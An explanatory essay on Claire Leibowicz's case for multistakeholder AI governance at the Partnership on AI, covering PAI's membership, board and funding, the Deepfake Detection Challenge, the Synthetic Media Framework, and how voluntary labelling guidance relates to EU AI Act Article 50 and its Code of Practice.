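# Claire Leibowicz on multistakeholder AI governance and the Partnership on AI

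## Leibowicz, the Partnership on AI and the idea of multistakeholder governance

Claire Leibowicz works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), especially of AI-generated images, video and audio. She works at the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit that large technology companies founded in 2016 and whose partners now include civil society groups, news organizations and universities. PAI brings these partners together to write voluntary guidance on AI for companies. Leibowicz thinks such a coalition can agree on workable rules before governments act, but she doesn't think those rules can replace law. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025), a study built around two PAI projects, concludes that voluntary guidance has to come before regulation and inform it. The strength of her position depends partly on who belongs to PAI, who sits on its board and who funds it, and partly on how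 much rules can change behavior when no court enforces them.

### Leibowicz's role

Leibowicz has worked at PAI since it began. According to the Copyright Society's *Claire Leibowicz* profile, she first helped develop and lead all of its program areas, including AI safety and the future of work, and then launched the AI and Media Integrity program. As head of that program, she led the two projects she mostly bases her argument on. One was PAI's part in governing Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition to build software that detects AI-made video. The other was PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media (the Framework), voluntary guidance launched in February 2023.

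Leibowicz's byline on *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health* (Leibowicz and Saltz, March 2026) gives her title as director of AI, Trust, and Society, though many biographies still call her head of AI and Media Integrity. In 2025, Partnership on AI's *How Can AI Fortify Informed and Connected Communities?* announced a new area of work, AI and Human Connection, that would build on the media program and take in chatbots and other "personlike" systems. Its first big subject is suicide, and in March 2026 PAI held a workshop for AI labs, mental health practitioners, policymakers and people who had lived through a crisis, for which Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) wrote the primer *AI and Suicide Prevention*. PAI plans to release guidance on how chatbots should respond to people in crisis, starting in late 2026 and with a final version in 2027. Partnership on AI's *AI & Human Connection*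 page describes the guidance as modelled on the Framework, the method Leibowicz worked out for deepfakes.

She is also a part-time academic. The Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Claire Leibowicz* lists her as a doctoral student since September 2021, with earlier degrees from Harvard (psychology and computer science) and Oxford, where her master's thesis was an ethnography of people taking smartphone photographs in museums. In her doctoral research, she studies what truth and authenticity mean in the digital era. In July 2022 the Rockefeller Foundation hosted her at its Bellagio Center for a project called "From Collaboration to Change: Enabling Multistakeholder Work That Impacts AI Governance". The idea for *Regulating Reality* came from that stay.

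Leibowicz's scholarship takes her own employer as its case. She discloses that she supports "the premise and promise of multistakeholder work", that she did the study in her own time, and that PAI had no editorial oversight of it. She doesn't mention among her competing interests that the Oxford Internet Institute is a PAI partner. None of this makes her wrong, but it does make her papers a different kind of evidence from PAI's publications. The work she signs gives her own view, while unsigned PAI guidance gives the view of an organization that needs to keep its partners.

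### Who belongs to PAI, who runs it and who pays

Accounts of PAI's founding differ slightly in emphasis. Leibowicz says that Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded it, and that Apple joined in 2017. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* says that a coalition of people from technology companies, civil society and academia founded it, and that the companies provided the first multi-year grants. Both accounts can be true if the companies initiated and funded PAI while outsiders helped set it up.

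Membership has grown. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 24* (2025) put it at 128 partners in 16 countries. Thirteen more joined in 2025, bringing the list in the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) to 141, and Partnership on AI announced another eight in October 2026. Only about 25 of the 141 are businesses. The rest are mostly universities, charities, advocacy groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), foundations and media organizations, with a few public bodies: three United Nations agencies and the state-run Korea AI Safety Institute. The list includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, which builds some of the strongest current models.

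The board looks different from the membership. Under PAI's bylaws, companies and non-profit organizations hold equal numbers of seats. At the start that meant six and six, with Google and DeepMind sharing a seat that rotated between them. The roster in Partnership on AI's *Our Team* has 18 directors, nine from each side:

- from companies: Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI;
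- from elsewhere: the ACLU, AI Collaborative, the BBC, the Brookings Institution, Brown University, the Ford Foundation, the University of Pretoria, the University of Washington and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation.

Three directors have since left, two from companies and one from a university. Partnership on AI replaced them with people from Google DeepMind, IBM and The Why Not Lab, a small labour-focused consultancy. If The Why Not Lab counts as non-profit, the balance between company and non-profit directors did not change.

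OpenAI's history shows that it isn't always obvious whether to count an organization as a company or a nonprofit. *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (Campus Technology, 2017) reported that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was among the directors who joined in January 2017. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and Amodei evidently filled one of the six non-profit seats. The nine-to-nine count above, however, is right only if OpenAI is counted as a company.

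ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a collection of tax records, lists Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as the organization's chair from 2017 to 2023. Jerremy Holland of Apple followed. In 2026 Partnership on AI appointed Jatin Aythora, who directs research and development at the BBC and is the first of the three from outside a technology company.

PAI's directors approve its overall strategy and new partners. According to PAI, they do not decide the substance of individual projects, an arrangement meant to stop them from dictating findings that suit their employers. Staff and steering committees drawn from the partners do the detailed work. Leibowicz oversaw the committee that helped create the Framework. Much therefore depends on program heads like her, who choose whom to invite and have to turn participants' disagreements into a text.

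Companies supplied 53% of PAI's revenue and philanthropy 47%, according to its report for 2025. Each company that joins makes an annual donation, while public-benefit partners pay no dues. PAI treats its main corporate funding as general operating support, so a company can't restrict its gift to a particular program, though it can decline to give again the next year.

Leibowicz says that the philanthropic share is growing. This is very likely right, since PAI started with grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, and it continues to receive foundation money. It recently announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a coalition of philanthropies. But tax filings are little help in measuring the trend. The latest, Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), covers 2024 and combines company and foundation gifts in a single line for contributions.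 The 53–47 split is PAI's own figure.

The filings are more useful for judging PAI's financial security. In 2024 PAI had its first surplus in six years, taking in $9.02 million and spending $8.37 million. Contributions made up 92.8% of its income, and most of the rest came from rent. PAI ran a deficit every year from 2019 through 2023, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million, according to ProPublica's records. They rose to $7.2 million by the end of 2024, enough for roughly ten months of spending. With reserves of that size, losing a large corporate or foundation donor would quickly affect PAI.

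Businesses account for fewer than a fifth of PAI's partners, half of its board and slightly more than half of its revenue. How "multistakeholder" PAI seems depends heavily on which of these numbers one looks at.

### What makes governance multistakeholder

Leibowicz attributes her definition to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, though she cites ICANNWiki, a separate reference site. By this definition, a multistakeholder process involves many parties, from different sectors and working at different scales, who learn together and pursue a common goal. They try to bring about structural change and reach agreements through cooperation. They "consciously deal with power and conflict" and combine bottom-up with top-down strategies.

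Much of this describes how the parties should work together. It doesn't specify who must take part, how the parties decide when they can't agree, or whether anyone has to obey the result. Governments may take part or stay away. The clause about power is the most demanding, because a body could include every relevant sector and still fail to satisfy it if some members could safely ignore the others. PAI tries to meet this demand with equal board seats and free membership for charities, but these don't remove the difference in resources between Microsoft and a small human rights group.

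Multistakeholder governance is easy to confuse with three other arrangements. In industry self-regulation, companies write their own rules, alone or through a trade body, and outsiders at most advise. In a public consultation, a government asks for views and then makes the decision itself. In a treaty, states negotiate with one another, and only those that join are bound. These categories can overlap. The lawyer Marco Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, lists PAI among "industry-led" frameworks and uses it to illustrate the limits of private self-regulation, focusing on its founders and its lack of any supervisory authority. Leibowicz focuses on its membership and the way its partners work together, and presents it as one of the most mature and institutionally diverse organizations in its field.

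### Soft law, hard law and a label on a video

Pasqua defines soft law as non-binding norms, principles and guidelines that are meant to influence behaviour but lack direct legal enforcement. People comply because they fear for their reputation, because others are watching, or because they agreed to the norm. Hard law is binding and backed by legal penalties. Soft law is attractive because a coalition can revise a guideline in months as the technology changes, and legislators can see what happens before they write a statute, but a firm under commercial pressure can drop it.

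Who writes a rule does not determine how binding it is. Governments also produce soft law, such as the voluntary commitments signed by leading AI companies that the White House published in July 2023, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

A rule requiring labels on AI-made video needs a definition of which videos it covers. Leibowicz, adapting a 2023 US executive order, uses "synthetic media" for images, videos and audio clips that algorithms, including AI, have generated or significantly altered. To make "significantly" more precise, she cites PAI's definition, which covers content that is "highly realistic" and that the average person would not identify as synthetic. Read on its own, PAI's definition is narrower. An obviously artificial cartoon made with AI fits the executive order's wording but not PAI's, so whether the cartoon needs a label depends on which definition the rule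 uses.

Suppose a single video platform writes the rule. Several did something like this around 2019 and 2020, when they were worried about the US election. The platform picks the definition, the wording of the label and the exceptions. It can enforce the rule quite strictly on its own users by labelling or removing their posts. It can also abandon the rule whenever it likes, and another platform may have a different rule or none.

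If a coalition like PAI writes the rule, the platform has to argue it out with people who want other things. Journalists use synthetic faces and voices to protect their sources, and would want a label that doesn't make an honest report look fake. Human rights defenders worry that viewers will come to dismiss genuine footage of abuses. Companies that sell video generators have to consider whether their tools should mark a file when a user creates it, before it reaches a platform. The resulting rule will probably have more exceptions than the platform's own, and it can assign duties to several kinds of organization. But it applies only to organizations that choose to adopt it, and PAI can't fine one that stops labelling, so it binds the platform less tightly than the platform's own rule binds users.

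A government consultation might hear from the same journalists, campaigners and companies, but they would be addressing officials, who could take up any suggestion or none and wouldn't need the participants to agree. The consultation may lead to a non-binding guideline or a draft of a binding law.

The parties to a treaty are states. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, followed broad consultations, but its obligations fall on the parties that join it. A labelling clause in such a treaty would oblige governments to act, and a video platform would normally be affected only after a government had put the clause into domestic law.

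The EU AI Act contains labelling requirements for synthetic media, and China has its own labelling measures. A firm covered by such a law has to label synthetic media whether or not it has joined a coalition, and a regulator can penalize it if it doesn't. But a mistake, such as a badly drawn definition of "AI-generated", is much harder to correct once it is in the law.

Leibowicz doesn't use the term "soft law" in *Regulating Reality*. She writes of "voluntary" guidance and guidelines, which she counts as one part of AI governance alongside norms, standards, regulation and technical measures. Leibowicz points out that being voluntary doesn't by itself distinguish PAI's work from a government's, since governments also issue voluntary standards, for example through the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. PAI's guidance is soft law in Pasqua's sense, but it is also nongovernmental,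 so PAI has neither a legislature's authority nor a regulator's powers to use when a partner loses interest.

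## The argument for coalitions and the two projects behind it

Leibowicz needs a reason to think that writing unenforceable guidance together is worth the trouble. She doesn't set her argument out in numbered steps, but in *Regulating Reality* and her earlier papers it runs roughly like this:

1. Synthetic media affects many groups, and affects them differently.
2. Technology companies know how the tools work, while journalists, human rights workers and others know what harm they do.
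3. These groups will share what they know only if they trust each other. Trust takes years, so the work has to begin early.
4. An independent convener makes it possible for them to speak frankly.

If all this is right, a coalition can write better-informed rules than any member could alone and have them ready when legislators start work.

The first premise is hard to deny. Artists, for example, want to use the new tools but don't want companies to train AI on their work without consent. But the premise doesn't show that all these groups should negotiate a single text, when each could comment separately in a public consultation. The people with the most at stake may not take part in the negotiations anyway. A teenager whose classmates have made fake sexual images of her doesn't belong to PAI, and at best an organization represents her.

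The second premise is easier to attack. Academics also have the technical knowledge to build deepfake generators and detectors, and companies learn a lot about harm from their own users' complaints. But only the companies control their products. If that is the real reason to invite them, the coalition is more of a negotiation than an exchange of knowledge, and the outsiders need some leverage. Leibowicz would probably accept part of this, since under her definition of a multistakeholder process, participants should deal consciously with power.

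The best evidence against the third premise comes from Leibowicz's own interviews. A civil society participant told her about a "shifting willingness" among technology companies to make rules with others, evidently meaning that they had become less willing. The participant partly blamed the threat of regulation and the political fights over content moderation. This is one person's account, and Leibowicz doesn't say how many others shared it. But if it's right, years of trust-building didn't keep the companies willing once their incentives changed. One could reply that PAI had already written its guidance by then, which is a reason to start early. The drawback of starting early is that the technology keeps changing. An industry interviewee warned that policies "become irrelevant very quickly".

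Leibowicz supports the fourth premise mostly with participants' impressions, such as one civil society interviewee's view that PAI has "just enough distance" from Facebook.

### What the interviews found

Leibowicz released *Regulating Reality* as a preprint in February 2025, and the journal *Policy & Internet* published a revised version in 2026. She first reviewed the two PAI projects and drew her interview questions from the themes she found. She then interviewed 23 people for an hour each. Thirteen came from organizations that had taken part in at least one project: seven from industry, three from media and three from civil society. She chose them deliberately, giving priority to those who had worked on both projects. Several others declined because of employer constraints. The remaining ten were policymakers, six from North America and four from Europe, whom she found by snowball sampling,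 in which each contact leads to others. She included them partly because they might be more critical of PAI.

This is a reasonable way to learn how insiders think, but it can't show that coalitions produce better rules. Leibowicz didn't compare the coalitions' rules with rules that companies or governments wrote by themselves. She also acknowledges that people who join such projects tend to believe in them already.

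All the interviewees said that governance goes better when participants trust each other and understand each other's incentives. A civil society advocate said that trust comes from "early and ongoing" conversations in which people feel able to "stretch their institutional perspective". A media executive said that with enough trust, people can stop defending corporate positions and work on the problem.

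The interviewees described those positions bluntly. One policymaker said companies have two motivations, "making money and not breaking the law". A media participant said platforms and broadcasters jealously guard every bit of space on their screens, which makes it hard to agree on a common label. An industry participant was surprised at how hard it was to get even minimal agreement among the companies. Leibowicz concludes that participants need "radical honesty" about corporate interests. That seems sensible, but being honest about an incentive doesn't remove it, and she also expects regulation to help.

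Trust didn't produce agreement on whether synthetic media does more harm than good. Ten interviewees thought its overall effect was negative, and eight declined to answer or thought the matter too complicated. Leibowicz says four thought it was positive, but her breakdown by sector adds up to five, which would also bring the total to 23.

Her findings on timing make the third premise more important and harder to act on. From 2017 to 2022, participants felt they had time to prepare. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, the press and governments wanted answers quickly, and people felt they had to make rules without good evidence about the technology's effects. That left less time for the slow conversations that build trust. Leibowicz argues that the PAI projects had an impact because participants had got to know each other and the field before the rush began. This may be true of PAI,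 but it's less encouraging for anyone who wants to start a coalition now.

From this she derives four conditions that voluntary, nongovernmental rules must meet to have an effect: they must precede and inform regulation, be independent, center civil society alongside industry, and embolden participants to press for change at their own institutions. She attributes the last condition only to "some" interviewees. Leibowicz offers no way to measure any of the four. "Center" could mean an equal number of seats or a real chance of overruling a company, and outsiders rarely see the arguments employees have inside their own firms. The two PAI projects show more clearly what the conditions mean in practice.

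### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook, Microsoft, PAI and academics from several universities announced the Challenge in September 2019. Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site* put the company's contribution at more than $10 million in awards and grants. PAI set up a steering committee to advise on the rules. Its members came from Amazon, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Facebook, Microsoft, *The New York Times*, the anti-misinformation group First Draft, the human rights group WITNESS and XPRIZE, which runs prize competitions.

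WITNESS, which helps people use video to document abuses, was open about what it wanted. WITNESS's *Governing Deepfakes Detection to Ensure Supports Global Needs* listed three priorities:

- detection methods that people outside the US and Europe could obtain and use;
- results that a journalist could explain to a skeptical audience;
- relevance to the videos that fact-checkers really see, which are often only partly fake and have lost quality as people compressed and reshared them.

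Some of the people WITNESS consulted doubted that deepfakes should be the first priority. In Brazil, journalists and fact-checkers pointed out that they still had no easy way to catch "shallowfakes", such as an old clip with a false caption. WITNESS (2020) cited a survey of fact-checks from the coronavirus crisis in which 59% of the videos were existing footage that someone had reworked or put in a false context, and even a perfect deepfake detector would have been little help with those.

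Facebook did give the committee a say in some decisions. In *On AI & Media Integrity*, a post on PAI's blog, Leibowicz (2019) credited the committee with helping to shape the scoring, the leaderboard, the entry requirements and the terms of access to the competing models. She didn't say which of its suggestions Facebook accepted, so it's hard to tell how much difference the committee made.

The clearest limit on the committee's influence was that PAI formed it too late to have any input on the dataset, as WITNESS pointed out. Facebook took advice on the videos from researchers at eight universities, so technical experts helped design the test, but the people who knew the harms joined after the most important choices had been made. The committee did not control the schedule, and its late arrival supports Leibowicz's view that outsiders have to come in early.

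WITNESS's request for explainable results didn't affect the ranking either. Facebook chose the winners by log loss, which penalizes mistakes more heavily the more confident the model was. Log loss doesn't measure whether a journalist could understand how a model reached its answer.

PAI published its report on the Challenge in March 2020, while entries were still open, so most of its advice could only help future competitions. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), PAI recommended involving outside groups early, adding criteria for explainability and spending some of the prize money on design. It also proposed releasing code to selected parties at once and to everyone six to twelve months later, to give defenders a head start. Leibowicz (2020), in *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge*, stressed that journalists, fact-checkers and civil society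 groups needed better access to detection tools. WITNESS was pleased to find many of its concerns in the recommendations but still had "critical concerns" about access around the world.

Meta's (then Facebook's) *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reported a best accuracy of 82.56% on the public test set. On 10,000 videos that the entrants had never seen, the winner among 2,114 participants scored 65.18%, while guessing would get 50%. The model that led the public leaderboard dropped to about 57% and 905th place on these videos (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, 2021).

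Such a detector would be less useful than even its 65% accuracy suggests, because real videos vastly outnumber fake ones. Suppose one video in a thousand is fake and the detector is right 65% of the time about both real and fake videos. Out of 100,000 videos, it would correctly flag 65 fakes and wrongly flag about 35,000 real videos, so fewer than one in 500 of its warnings would be right.

Facebook said it would help the winners release their code, after three universities had tested the models for weaknesses. In its announcement, it did not mention giving journalists a head start. Engadget reported that Facebook did not plan to use the winning models on its own site soon because it already had a detector. Published code is also of little use to a newsroom with no engineers. In May 2020 PAI brought together around 40 people from journalism, human rights, technology and other fields to discuss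 this gap, as its *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools* describes.

Corporate reluctance was only part of the problem of access. Leibowicz and colleagues also describe a "detection dilemma": the more people can use a detector, the more easily someone can learn to evade it. They worked on this with ten people from media, industry and human rights, in three one-hour workshops followed by a three-week review. They proposed grading access by trust. A few trusted organizations would share the strongest detectors. Civil society hubs would vet journalists, train them and give them monitored access to weaker detectors. The hubs could refer the most serious cases to organizations with better tools.

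This proposal is probably the project's best argument for the coalition. Journalists wanted wide access and security specialists had reason to fear it, and the proposal accounts for both. But others would have to fund it and carry it out, and Leibowicz and colleagues warned that poorer countries could still have little access. When Leibowicz interviewed participants years later, one from civil society was surprised at how little detection had improved since the Challenge.

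### The Framework

PAI had more control over its second project. It developed the Framework for over a year with feedback from more than 100 stakeholders, and no single company owned the result. *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, the Framework's full text, addresses three audiences:

- **Builders** make the tools and infrastructure. They should explain what their tools can do, publish a policy on acceptable use and give people ways to disclose that content is synthetic.
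- **Creators** range from production companies to hobbyists. They should be open about how they obtained consent from the people they depict, and disclose synthetic elements, especially where not knowing would change how people see the content.
- **Distributors** include broadcasters and social media platforms. They should disclose synthetic content when they "confidently detect" it, and act promptly when they learn that they are spreading something harmful.

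An organization can belong to more than one group. A platform with its own image generator is both a builder and a distributor.

The Framework distinguishes two kinds of disclosure. Direct disclosure is something a viewer or listener can notice, such as a label, a visible watermark or a spoken disclaimer. Indirect disclosure is embedded in the file for software to read, for example as signed metadata that records where an image came from. The two can work together when an image generator embeds a signal and a platform reads it and shows users a label. The platform then doesn't have to infer from the pixels whether the image is AI-generated, a kind of task the models in the Detection Challenge performed badly. But people can strip metadata from a file, and PAI acknowledges that making disclosure durable is an open research problem.

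Much of the wording is gentle. Builders should "make best efforts" or "take steps", and PAI tells readers to think of the document as a constitution, not a set of laws. Organizations that formally join agree to take part in PAI's community of practice and to contribute a yearly case example or analysis of how the Framework applies to their work. PAI doesn't audit or certify them.

The reporting duty is meant to make up for some of this. In *From Principles to Practices*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) admit that PAI couldn't strictly mandate the guidelines. But it could insist on case studies, which civil society could use to hold companies accountable.

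The first round went well by that standard, since all of the first ten supporters delivered, though their case studies appeared about a year after the launch. Leibowicz and Cardona present 11 case studies, one by PAI itself and the others by Adobe, the BBC, Bumble, CBC/Radio-Canada, D-ID, OpenAI, Respeecher, Synthesia, TikTok and WITNESS. Eight more organizations had joined by then but hadn't yet been through the process. With 18 supporters, a full set would now mean 18 reports every year.

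In one case, the BBC swapped the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous to protect their anonymity, and told viewers so in the narration and captions. In another, CBC considered using AI to conceal a news source's identity but decided against it, partly because it thought audiences weren't familiar enough with the technology and partly because the software provider took so little responsibility. Both decisions fit the Framework. Another newsroom would learn more from comparing the two than from the Framework's general advice on disclosure.

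Leibowicz and Cardona describe the collection as "in essence, case law". The comparison is generous, because each organization chose its own case and wrote its own account, and PAI's open template let organizations discuss a hard decision or just describe a general policy. Leibowicz and Cardona say PAI pushed for more detail, and they doubt that a voluntary exercise will be enough to get companies to document their difficult decisions.

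In spring 2024 Meta, one of the later supporters, began labeling posts on Facebook and Instagram "Made with AI", relying partly on signals that other companies' software had embedded in the files. Photographers soon complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. The signal could be accurate, since the photographer had used an AI tool, but "Made with AI" suggested that the picture was fabricated. Meta changed the label to "AI info" in July, and in September it moved the notice into a menu when AI had only edited the image. It then described the change in its case study for PAI.

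The case shows that a distributor could confidently detect a trace of AI, disclose it as the Framework recommends, and still mislead people. Leibowicz and Cardona had already noticed this problem in the first round of cases, and wanted a future version to be clearer about when something is "synthetic enough" to need a direct label. Several of Leibowicz's interviewees went further, including a policymaker who thought "synthetic or not" was the wrong question because people want to know whether they should trust what they see.

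The evidence for the reporting duty is more mixed. A written account of why a label failed can help another platform avoid the same mistake. But the photographers found the fault, and Meta announced its changes before it wrote the case study. Without audits, PAI also could not check how many photographs Meta had mislabelled or whether the new label worked better.

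## How voluntary rules relate to the EU AI Act and other laws

A regulator could make Meta hand over figures like these. In a November 2024 interview for the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*, Leibowicz said that the Framework "doesn't replace regulation or policymaker activity". PAI wanted to act before policymakers did and show what different organizations were doing. Policymakers were an intended audience but took no active part in the drafting, partly, she said, because PAI started this work in 2019, when governments were less interested in the subject.

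One might claim that voluntary rules come before the law, change what it says, and remain useful once it exists. Each claim needs different evidence, because legislators can ignore earlier guidance, and guidance that never influenced a law may still help companies comply with it.

### What the interviewees thought

In *Regulating Reality*, a policymaker told Leibowicz that "voluntary commitments are all bogus" and gave the example of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards are voluntary. The policymaker said companies love NIST and "send them Valentine's Day cards" because they can win approval by claiming to follow its guidelines, which nobody enforces. If that's right, having a government agency set the rules instead of a nonprofit makes little difference unless the agency can also punish companies that break them.

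An industry participant who had worked on voluntary commitments was nearly as negative, and said they don't motivate "action of any kind, let alone collective action", though they do help outsiders understand why companies sign them. The criticism is awkward for Leibowicz because the participant's organization had joined at least one of her projects.

Other interviewees saw voluntary rules as preparation for legislation. Another industry participant called them "an important first step to get convergence" and a way to find out what belongs in law. A policymaker who hadn't taken part in PAI's projects thought it very important for civil society and government to "push the boundaries" on what the rules should be. Leibowicz counts this view as support for well-timed voluntary work by a mix of sectors. But the policymaker included government, and the words Leibowicz quotes don't mention companies.

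These views conflict less than they seem to. A guideline can fail to change any company's behavior and still give a legislator a decent definition of synthetic media. The "all bogus" complaint is a good reason not to rely on voluntary rules for compliance, but they can still serve as a rough draft for legislation. Leibowicz mostly accepts this. She reports that many interviewees thought voluntary guidance could only provide evidence for regulation, not replace it.

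One policymaker was not worried about how hard it is to correct a law, saying that "whatever regime was put into place can be amended". That's true, but the EU took about three years to adopt the AI Act after proposing it, and image generators changed a great deal in that time.

### Which came first?

Article 50 of the AI Act, which places duties on providers and deployers, addresses many of the same issues as the Framework. Garina (2026) explains in *What the EU's New AI Code of Practice Means for Labeling Deepfakes* that providers develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, while deployers use them in their professional work. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 22 months before PAI launched the Framework. The proposal already contained some of the duties under a different article number, and legislators added the rest before adopting the Act in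 2024.

| Duty in Article 50 | Who has it | In the April 2021 proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Providers | Yes |
| Mark synthetic output in a form that machines can read | Providers | No |
| Tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorization | Deployers | Yes |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployers | Yes |
| Disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | Deployers | No |

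Before the Framework came out, the Commission had proposed that anyone using AI to make realistic but false images, audio or video should say so, which is close to PAI's direct disclosure. PAI's earlier report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge stressed the need to tell the public about manipulated media. EU officials could in principle have read that report, but Leibowicz doesn't trace the proposal to it.

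Machine-readable marking supports Leibowicz's view better. The 2021 proposal did not require it, PAI recommended indirect disclosure in February 2023, and the Act adopted the following year included the duty. The Framework also came before all five duties in a weaker sense, because its supporters had more than three years of practice before Article 50 took effect.

### What would show influence

PAI was one of several groups recommending machine-readable marks, so European legislators could have taken the idea from another source. Leibowicz notes that Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and *The New York Times* began an initiative on signed metadata in 2020. It later became a technical standard, run by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The voluntary commitments that the White House published in July 2023 also covered signals that content is AI-generated.

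Good evidence of PAI's influence would be an amendment whose sponsor credited PAI, or a draft that moved in PAI's direction soon after PAI had asked for something few others wanted. Distinctive wording would also help, but Article 50 doesn't use PAI's terms "direct disclosure" and "indirect disclosure". Its structure is different too. The Framework has guidance for builders, creators and distributors, while Article 50 doesn't impose a duty on a platform merely because it distributes someone else's deepfake. Chinese rules do cover platforms and end users, as Paul Friedl points out in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026). EU legislators may have left platforms to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Still, if they had worked closely from the Framework, Article 50 would probably reflect more of its three-part division.

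In the 2024 interview, Leibowicz said that PAI had "greatly shaped the thinking and writing" of a group on synthetic content at NIST's AI Safety Institute. She also said that the Federal Trade Commission, legislators in the US, and bodies in the UK, Europe, the UN and the OECD had incorporated PAI's guidance. She didn't name a report, rule or passage in any of these cases, so readers can't check her claims from the interview alone.

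The claim about NIST is the easiest to believe. PAI took part in NIST's work and hosted a workshop with it in March 2024, which Leibowicz (2024) describes in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*. This shows that PAI had access, but evidence of influence would be changes in NIST's drafts that followed PAI's comments. A citation would establish only that NIST had read PAI's work, because NIST might have written the same thing without it.

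### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content is a better place to look for influence because its drafts are available. It is also a test of whether voluntary rules are useful once a law exists. Article 50 requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", which gives engineers little to build from. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts wrote the Code over three rounds of consultation to give companies more concrete guidance.

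PAI joined the working groups. Its unsigned *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice*, which gives PAI's view of the second draft, supports three layers of marking:

- signed metadata attached to the file;
- an invisible watermark in the content itself;
- a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the content that lets a company check whether its system produced it.

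The drafts already required two layers. PAI said that nobody should reduce the three without an independent evaluation of how well the marks work.

PAI also objected that model-level marking had disappeared between drafts. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around it, such as an app. Many companies build apps on models they didn't make, so if a model marks everything it generates, those apps produce marked content from the start. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) would have required model providers who signed it to do this marking. PAI complained that an idea with "broad buy-in in 2023 from key players" had been dropped after only a short period for comment.

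In the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), model providers are "encouraged" to mark content at the model level, so "disappeared" is slightly too strong. The experts explained that they had made measures voluntary where these went beyond the Act. Article 50 of the Act places the marking duty on providers of systems. PAI admitted a legitimate case against a mandate, which could burden smaller developers and open-source projects.

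The final text, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 June 2026. Several other firm commitments had gone the same way:

| Measure | First draft, December 2025 | Final Code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marking by the model | Commitment for model providers | Encouraged |
| Record of how content was made and edited | Commitment, where technically possible | Encouraged |
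| Fingerprinting, or logging of outputs | Commitment, where necessary | Optional |
| Forensic detection, which works without marks | Commitment for model providers | Optional |
| Built-in option to add a visible label | Commitment, on by default | Encouraged |

Signatories must normally put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark in images, audio and video. For plain text, which can't carry metadata, a watermark is enough. A company may eventually use a single technique if it can prove that it works as well as both together. The Code's second draft required "independently verified benchmarks" as proof. Under the final version, companies can rely on documented internal tests, subject to review by the authorities, until recognized benchmarks exist. PAI had wanted independent evaluation first.

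So PAI lost on the third layer, on model-level marking and probably on independent evaluation. It did better on access to detectors. PAI had recommended tiered access because of the detection dilemma, and the final Code lets companies restrict forensic results to verified experts, although detectors that read the marks must normally be free and open to the public. But the Code's drafters said they allowed the restriction because forensic tools weren't yet good enough, so they may have reached the same conclusion as PAI for a different reason.

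Industry pushed in the other direction. Google, whose AI lab has a seat on PAI's board, wrote that the first draft contained requirements "with no basis in the AIA" (the AI Act), and it thought many provisions in the second draft still lacked a clear basis. That complaint alone doesn't show that Google opposed model-level marking. In a separate paper, the software trade association BSA called multiple marks disproportionate for lower-risk content. It also warned that companies using another firm's model can't watermark text unless they have access to the process that generates it. BSA used this to argue for flexibility, but it is also a decent argument for PAI's position, because if the app developer can't add the watermark, the model provider is the obvious one to do it.

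WITNESS, which supports PAI's Framework and also worked on the Code, called the Code real progress but objected that it only requires companies to flag content as AI-made, without recording where it came from or what someone changed (WITNESS, 2026). It also wanted developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to mark what these models produce. The Code's first draft would have required these developers to build a mark into the model's weights, though according to its glossary this offers limited security because the watermarking key is distributed with the model.

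The Code is good evidence that voluntary rules can be useful alongside a law, at least for companies. It is weaker evidence for coalitions like PAI, because the experts controlled the drafting and didn't need the participants to agree, which makes the process closer to a government consultation. The law gave the Code force but also limited how far it went, because the experts treated anything beyond Article 50 as optional.

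### Who signed, and when the duties apply

As of 18 November, 266 organizations had signed the Code (European Commission, 2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the section for providers, as did Anthropic, which isn't a PAI partner. The Framework has 18 supporters.

The comparison slightly favors the Code, since signing it has a legal benefit. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate, so signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. According to the Commission, non-signatories have to persuade different national authorities, case by case, that their own methods are good enough. A company that refuses to sign still has to obey Article 50, which also answers part of the "all bogus" complaint.

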